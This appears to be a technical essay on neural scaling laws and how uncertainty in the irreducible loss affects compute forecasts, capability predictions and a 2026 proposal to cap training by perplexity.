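L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

The fraction keeps the loss between the floor and the loss of random guessing, as Alabdulmohsin's form does. The last term in h represents overfitting. It grows with model size, so a model can be too large for its data, which the two-variable formula does not allow.

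On five published sets of language-model runs, this form had the lowest median error both on the runs that used the most compute and on those that used the most data. On Hoffmann's highest-compute runs, its error was 0.8 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the two-variable formula. The upper limit L₀ made little difference on the language data, which agrees with Alabdulmohsin's results for language models.

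These better predictions did not come with a well-determined floor:

| Runs | E, two-variable formula | E, coupled form | E, saturating form (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's | 1.82 | not reported | 1.46 (0.42 to 1.88) |
| Farseer | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.27) |
| SK-Grid | 1.75 | 1.14 | not fitted |

Figures are comparable only within a row, because the text and units differ between rows. In every row, the richer formula gives a lower E. For Hoffmann's runs, the term meant for overfitting hardly depends on model size, so it acts as a second data term. Its exponent is only 0.18, so it falls slowly as data increases and accounts for some of the loss that would otherwise be included in E. The interval for E includes Epoch's 1.82, but also values less than a quarter as large.

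Repeating data causes flattening that the two-variable formula leaves out. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to runs that used each token once, then applied it to runs with repeated data as though every repeat were new text. The losses were higher than predicted. Each extra pass widened the gap by more than the one before, and the gap was largest for models that were large relative to their unique data. If a scaling ladder reuses the same text more often as its models grow, repetition will raise the losses of its largest runs, and a fit without a term for repetition will include part of that increase in its estimate of E.

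### Does the compute-optimal advice survive?

Hoffmann's practical advice, about 20 training tokens per parameter, is less fragile than the estimate of E. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the published sizes of Hoffmann's models differ from the sizes implied by their designs, by 7.4 percent on average and up to 15.2 percent. They refitted the formula with three versions of the model sizes. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20.

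Larger artificial errors had more varied effects. Multiplying every model size by a constant changed the best ratio, but the new ratio was still the same at all compute budgets. Adding a constant, or introducing errors that grew with model size, made the ratio rise or fall with compute. The team concluded that developers can still rely on the advice. Their tests support this for errors in the parameter counts, but every test used the two-variable formula, so they cannot show what happens if that formula is wrong.

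Other studies give mixed evidence on whether the recommended model size depends on the formula. Barkeshli and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network and found that the best model size for Hoffmann's data grew as compute to the power 0.48, close to the formula's 0.51. On Farseer, however, the coupled form and the two-variable formula give optimal ratios that differ about tenfold at ten times the compute of the largest runs. The coupled form's ratio falls with compute on Farseer, as direct estimates from the losses also suggest, but rises on SK-Grid. The advice therefore seems robust to moderate counting errors and reliable near the scale of the original data, but far beyond that scale it depends on the formula.

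### Testing the shape of the curve

Barkeshli and colleagues checked their one-variable fits against an exponential curve,

L = a + b·e^(−cx)

which has the same number of constants as a power law plus a constant. They report that the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller for curves in data size and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller for curves in model size. For transformers trained on web text, the averages they give imply smaller advantages, of about 6 to 53 times for data and 9 to 15 times for model size.

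Even a sixfold advantage is clear evidence against the exponential, but the exponential is easy to rule out. Almost all of its decline happens within one or two orders of magnitude in x, while measured losses decline over many. It also has a floor, so the comparison tests how the loss approaches a floor, not whether one exists. A sum of two power laws without a constant would be much harder to rule out.

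Barkeshli and colleagues also cite *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009), which argues that a roughly straight log-log plot is weak evidence for a power law. Other distributions can look just as straight, and a least-squares line through the plot can give a badly wrong exponent. The paper's statistical tests do not carry over directly to scaling laws, because they are designed for probability distributions, such as the distribution of city sizes, while fitting a scaling law is a regression problem in which the researcher chooses x and measures L. Its general advice still applies. Researchers should estimate where the power law begins, as Alabdulmohsin's simulation also suggests, and compare the power law with specific alternatives before accepting it.

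Researchers can also choose between formulas by testing their predictions on held-out runs. Unbalanced runs, with very few or very many tokens per parameter, can distinguish the two-variable formula from the coupled form with relatively little compute. Videau and colleagues fitted both to a reduced set of SK-Grid runs, which included small models trained on varying amounts of data and models of varying size trained on little data. This set took about a fifth of the compute of the full set. On the three far runs, the two-variable formula had an average error of 14.6 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for the coupled form.

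No comparable shortcut exists for telling a floor from a very slow power law. The curves with E = 1.817 and E = 0 differ by only 0.04 nats at 10^12 parameters, a hundred times the size of the largest model used to match them. To separate them, a researcher would need carefully tuned runs at that scale with enough data, repeated with several seeds to average out the noise.

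## What does this change in forecasts of AI progress?

A scaling law can forecast the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute, or the compute it will need to reach a given loss. An error in the irreducible loss, E, causes a much larger error in the forecast of compute than in the forecast of loss.

### How an error in loss becomes an error in compute

The loss of compute-optimal models follows

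L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ)

so the reducible loss is R = K·C^(−γ), and the compute needed to reach it is

C = (K/R)^(1/γ)

Suppose that a developer forecasts the loss at some amount of compute, and the forecast is too low by δ. The model's reducible loss turns out to be R, when the forecast requires R − δ. To reach the forecast loss, the developer has to multiply the compute by

(R/(R − δ))^(1/γ)

With Epoch's constants, γ is 0.178 and 1/γ is about 5.6. A small percentage error in R therefore becomes an error about 5.6 times as large in compute:

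| Reducible loss (nats) | Compute at which the curve reaches it (operations) | Compute factor for an error of 0.004 nats | Compute factor for an error of 0.03 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 × 10^21 | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.12 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 7 × 10^24 | 1.26 | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 | 170 |

An error of 0.004 nats is only 0.2 percent of a loss of 2 nats, and 0.03 nats is about the standard error of Epoch's estimate of E. If the forecast loss is too low by as much as the reducible loss, no amount of compute will reach it. A forecast that is too high causes a smaller error in compute. At a reducible loss of 0.05 nats, a forecast that is 0.03 nats too high overstates the compute needed to reach the forecast loss by a factor of 14.

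These factors can also be converted into time. *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 12 each year. At that rate, a factor of 2.5 equals about four months of progress, and a factor of 170 equals about two years. The 14-fold to 146-fold disagreement that Mlodozeniec and Frei found among fits of nearly equal quality equals between one and two years.

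### Forecasts of loss that came true

Developers have predicted losses well despite the uncertainty in E. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models on OpenAI's own code. These models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss from this curve. OpenAI did not publish the constants, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss the fit treated as irreducible.

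Marin, the open project that built the Delphi suite, registered a forecast of the largest Delphi model's final loss before the result was known. That model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, which took about 10^23 operations. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that run and was within 0.2 percent of the final loss.

Epoch's constants give a rough idea of how demanding this test was, though they come from different text. They imply that the loss falls by 0.39 nats between 3 × 10^20 and 10^23 operations, so an error of 0.2 percent is about a hundredth of the fall. That error is also only about a fifth of the variation that Kaplan's team saw between random seeds. Either large runs vary much less than the team's small ones did, or the forecast's accuracy was partly luck.

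Marin also registered a loss forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. The finished model had a lower loss, which is good for the developer but still a forecasting error. The error would have made a forecast of the compute needed to reach a given loss too high.

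Accurate forecasts of loss are possible without an accurate E because they depend only on the sum E + K·C^(−γ), and errors in the two terms partly cancel. Suppose that the true curve has Epoch's constants and that a ladder runs from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 operations. A curve whose E is 0.1 nats too low can match the losses at both ends of the ladder if its γ is 0.160 instead of 0.178. In between, it is never more than about 0.008 nats off. The table extends both curves, along with a straight line through the same two points:

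| Compute (operations) | True curve, E = 1.817 (nats) | Curve with E = 1.717 (nats) | Straight line (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^20 | 2.422 | 2.422 | 2.422 |
| 10^23 | 2.032 | 1.995 | 1.710 |
| 10^26 | 1.880 | 1.809 | 1.130 |

At 10^23 operations, the wrong curve is too low by only 0.037 nats, or less than 2 percent of the loss, but reaching 1.995 nats would take nearly three times as much compute as the curve predicts. By 10^26 operations, the wrong curve has dropped below the true floor. A developer who used it to plan for a loss of 1.81 nats would choose a run of about 10^26 operations, although that loss is unreachable with any amount of compute.

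A test like Delphi's easily rules out the straight line, which is 0.32 nats too low at 10^23 operations, and can also narrow the range for E. In this example, a forecast within 0.004 nats would require an E within about 0.01 nats of the true value. But this assumes that a power law plus a constant is exactly right. When Videau's team changed the formula for their own runs, E fell by 0.6 nats and the predictions improved, so an accurate forecast is weak evidence that its estimate of E is correct.

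### Are the lines bending?

Public arguments about whether scaling is becoming less effective often depend on the shape of a log-log plot. Ord's Forethought essay begins with Kaplan's pure power law for compute, which has an exponent of 0.050, and defines a model's accuracy as 1/L. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times as much compute. Because Hoffmann's plot of loss against compute is not quite straight, Ord concludes that the resources required grow even faster than a power law, which he describes as worse scaling. He does not subtract an irreducible loss in either case.

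His description of the total loss is correct, but 1/L is a misleading measure of accuracy when the loss is near E. Under the two-variable formula, 1/L cannot exceed 1/E, which is 0.55 with Epoch's constants. A model with a loss of 1.90 nats scores 0.53, so a perfect predictor would be only about 5 percent more accurate by this measure. Raising any quantity with a ceiling appears to take unlimited resources as it nears that ceiling. If accuracy is defined as 1/R instead, the compute required grows as accuracy to the power 5.6, so doubling accuracy takes about 49 times as much compute.

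Ord notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. The table shows the losses that the two formulas give for compute-optimal models at these three budgets and at a fourth about 70 times larger than GPT-4's. They are not the losses of the GPT models.

| Compute (operations) | Loss, Kaplan's line (nats) | Loss, Epoch's constants (nats) | Reducible loss, Epoch's constants (nats) |
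|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^21 (GPT-2) | 2.19 | 2.20 | 0.381 |
| 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 1.77 | 1.99 | 0.177 |
| 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 1.43 | 1.90 | 0.084 |
| 1.4 × 10^27 | 1.16 | 1.86 | 0.039 |

The formulas agree at GPT-2's compute budget but diverge quickly at larger budgets. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the text and tokens differ. Kaplan's team calculated that their own formulas for compute and data would contradict each other at around 10^12 parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats. They suggested that this loss might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

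With Epoch's constants, the total loss falls by 9 percent over the first step, then by 5 and 2 percent, while the reducible loss falls by just over half at every step. The same curve can look like diminishing returns or steady progress depending on which loss is used, so a bend doesn't by itself show that scaling has stopped working.

The argument that the bend is only an effect of the floor also has a weakness, because it depends on the value of E. If the true floor were 0.1 nats lower and the losses were the same, the reducible loss would fall by 43, then 34, then 24 percent, so progress would be slowing by this measure too. Fitting E can't show whether the floor explains the whole bend, because the fit is built on the assumption that all the flattening comes from a floor.

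Even after subtracting E, each halving of the reducible loss still takes 49 times as much compute. This supports Ord's broader point that measures of quality improve much more slowly than resources grow. He adds that financial returns could grow faster than the technical measures do.

Figures from OpenAI show how easily a flat stretch in a loss curve can be mistaken for the irreducible loss. The company measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply. It has since reached about 0.76, so the irreducible loss for this code and tokeniser can't be much above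 that. Raschka (2026) takes the figures as evidence for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

The shape of this series may be partly an artefact, a possibility Ord has raised. thezvi considers this unlikely but notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also changed the models' size, data and training methods together over the series. A fall in the series therefore shows that the earlier level was not a floor, but it cannot be used to estimate the exponent of a scaling law.

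### From loss to ability

Most people who forecast AI progress care about what models can do, which can keep improving after the loss flattens. Henighan's team, for example, found that their image models kept getting better at classification after the original loss had levelled off. To forecast a particular ability, researchers must also estimate how it relates to the loss, and the importance of E depends on how they do this.

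Marin forecasts test scores in two stages. For multiple-choice tests, the scaling law first predicts the probability that a model will give to each answer. For tests in which the model writes code or works out a solution, it predicts the loss per byte on reference text. An S-shaped curve, fitted to models from other developers, then converts these predictions into the share of questions answered correctly. The first stage is necessary because models trained with less than about 10^21 operations score close to chance, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate, while the probabilities they give to the answers improve smoothly.

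Another approach leaves out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that when models have a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of their benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute. This avoids the unknown floor, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, where its logarithm is zero. Errors in a benchmark's answer key would lower the real ceiling somewhat, but researchers can check an answer key directly, unlike the entropy of text.

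E matters most in forecasts that use the reducible loss directly. Liu, in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, imagines a judge who reads a text and has to decide whether a person or a machine wrote it. The judge keeps track of how much more probable the text is under the human distribution than under the machine's. On human text, the logarithm of this ratio grows by an average of L − E per token, where E is the entropy of human writing. Liu lets the judge decide once the ratio reaches 10, which takes about

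ln 10/(L − E)

tokens. The better the model, the longer it can pass for human. At a reducible loss of 0.05 nats, an ideal judge needs about 46 tokens. If E is uncertain by 0.03 nats, the answer could be anywhere from 29 to 115. Unlike the loss forecasts, this one gets no help from cancelling errors, since it takes the measured loss as given and subtracts E from it.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would miss much of the recent progress, because developers continue to train a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, for instance, they reward the model for good outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. This is Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now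 chief science officer at Anthropic. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his figures, which compare pretraining loss with Anthropic's own index of capabilities:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but a lower index than o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

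Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast ability rises when pretraining loss stays the same. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as a linear function of pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (35 to 75 percent) came from something other than a lower loss.

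This estimate does not depend on E, because subtracting a constant from every loss changes only the intercept of a linear fit. It would depend on E if the formula related ability to the logarithm of the reducible loss. The linear fit explained 90 percent of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text or other material instead of code. He is unsure whether it holds for the leading closed models.

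### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

OpenAI published its loss figures to support a policy proposal. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which major new capabilities are expected at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, based on extrapolation from recent progress. The passage does not specify which capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea of common limits in a post quoted by thezvi. In an essay on 30 November 2026, he and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. According to The Rupture Brief, neither their essay nor Pachocki's provides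 for outside checks.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises: comparing laboratories, the distance between perplexity and practical safety tests, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown irreducible loss, E. A limit on the measured loss can be enforced without knowing E, but its meaning depends on E. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44 percent of the reducible loss if E were 0.60, and 15 percent if E were 0.30. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about this uncertainty, because they think E bears on when to apply a limit and they already favour slowing down now.

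Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about companies gaming the limit. A model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because its loss on those tokens is −ln 0, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep finding better algorithms while a limit is in force, which would allow a sudden jump in capabilities if someone broke the limit or the developers relaxed it.

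Losses per token can't be compared directly between companies that use different tokenisers. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokeniser splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would have a lower loss per token even if they predicted the text equally well. Measuring loss per byte on a shared set of documents would remove this difference. At present, each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves.

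Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, as his figures for GPT-4o and o3 show. Developers could change the measured loss by altering their training or the format of the test. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He proposed combining several measures, and The Rupture Brief reports that he also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

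If Ivanov's estimate holds for closed models, a cap on pretraining loss could at most cut the pace of progress by about half, which he considers better than nothing. Larsen and colleagues similarly support the proposal but prefer other ways to slow development.
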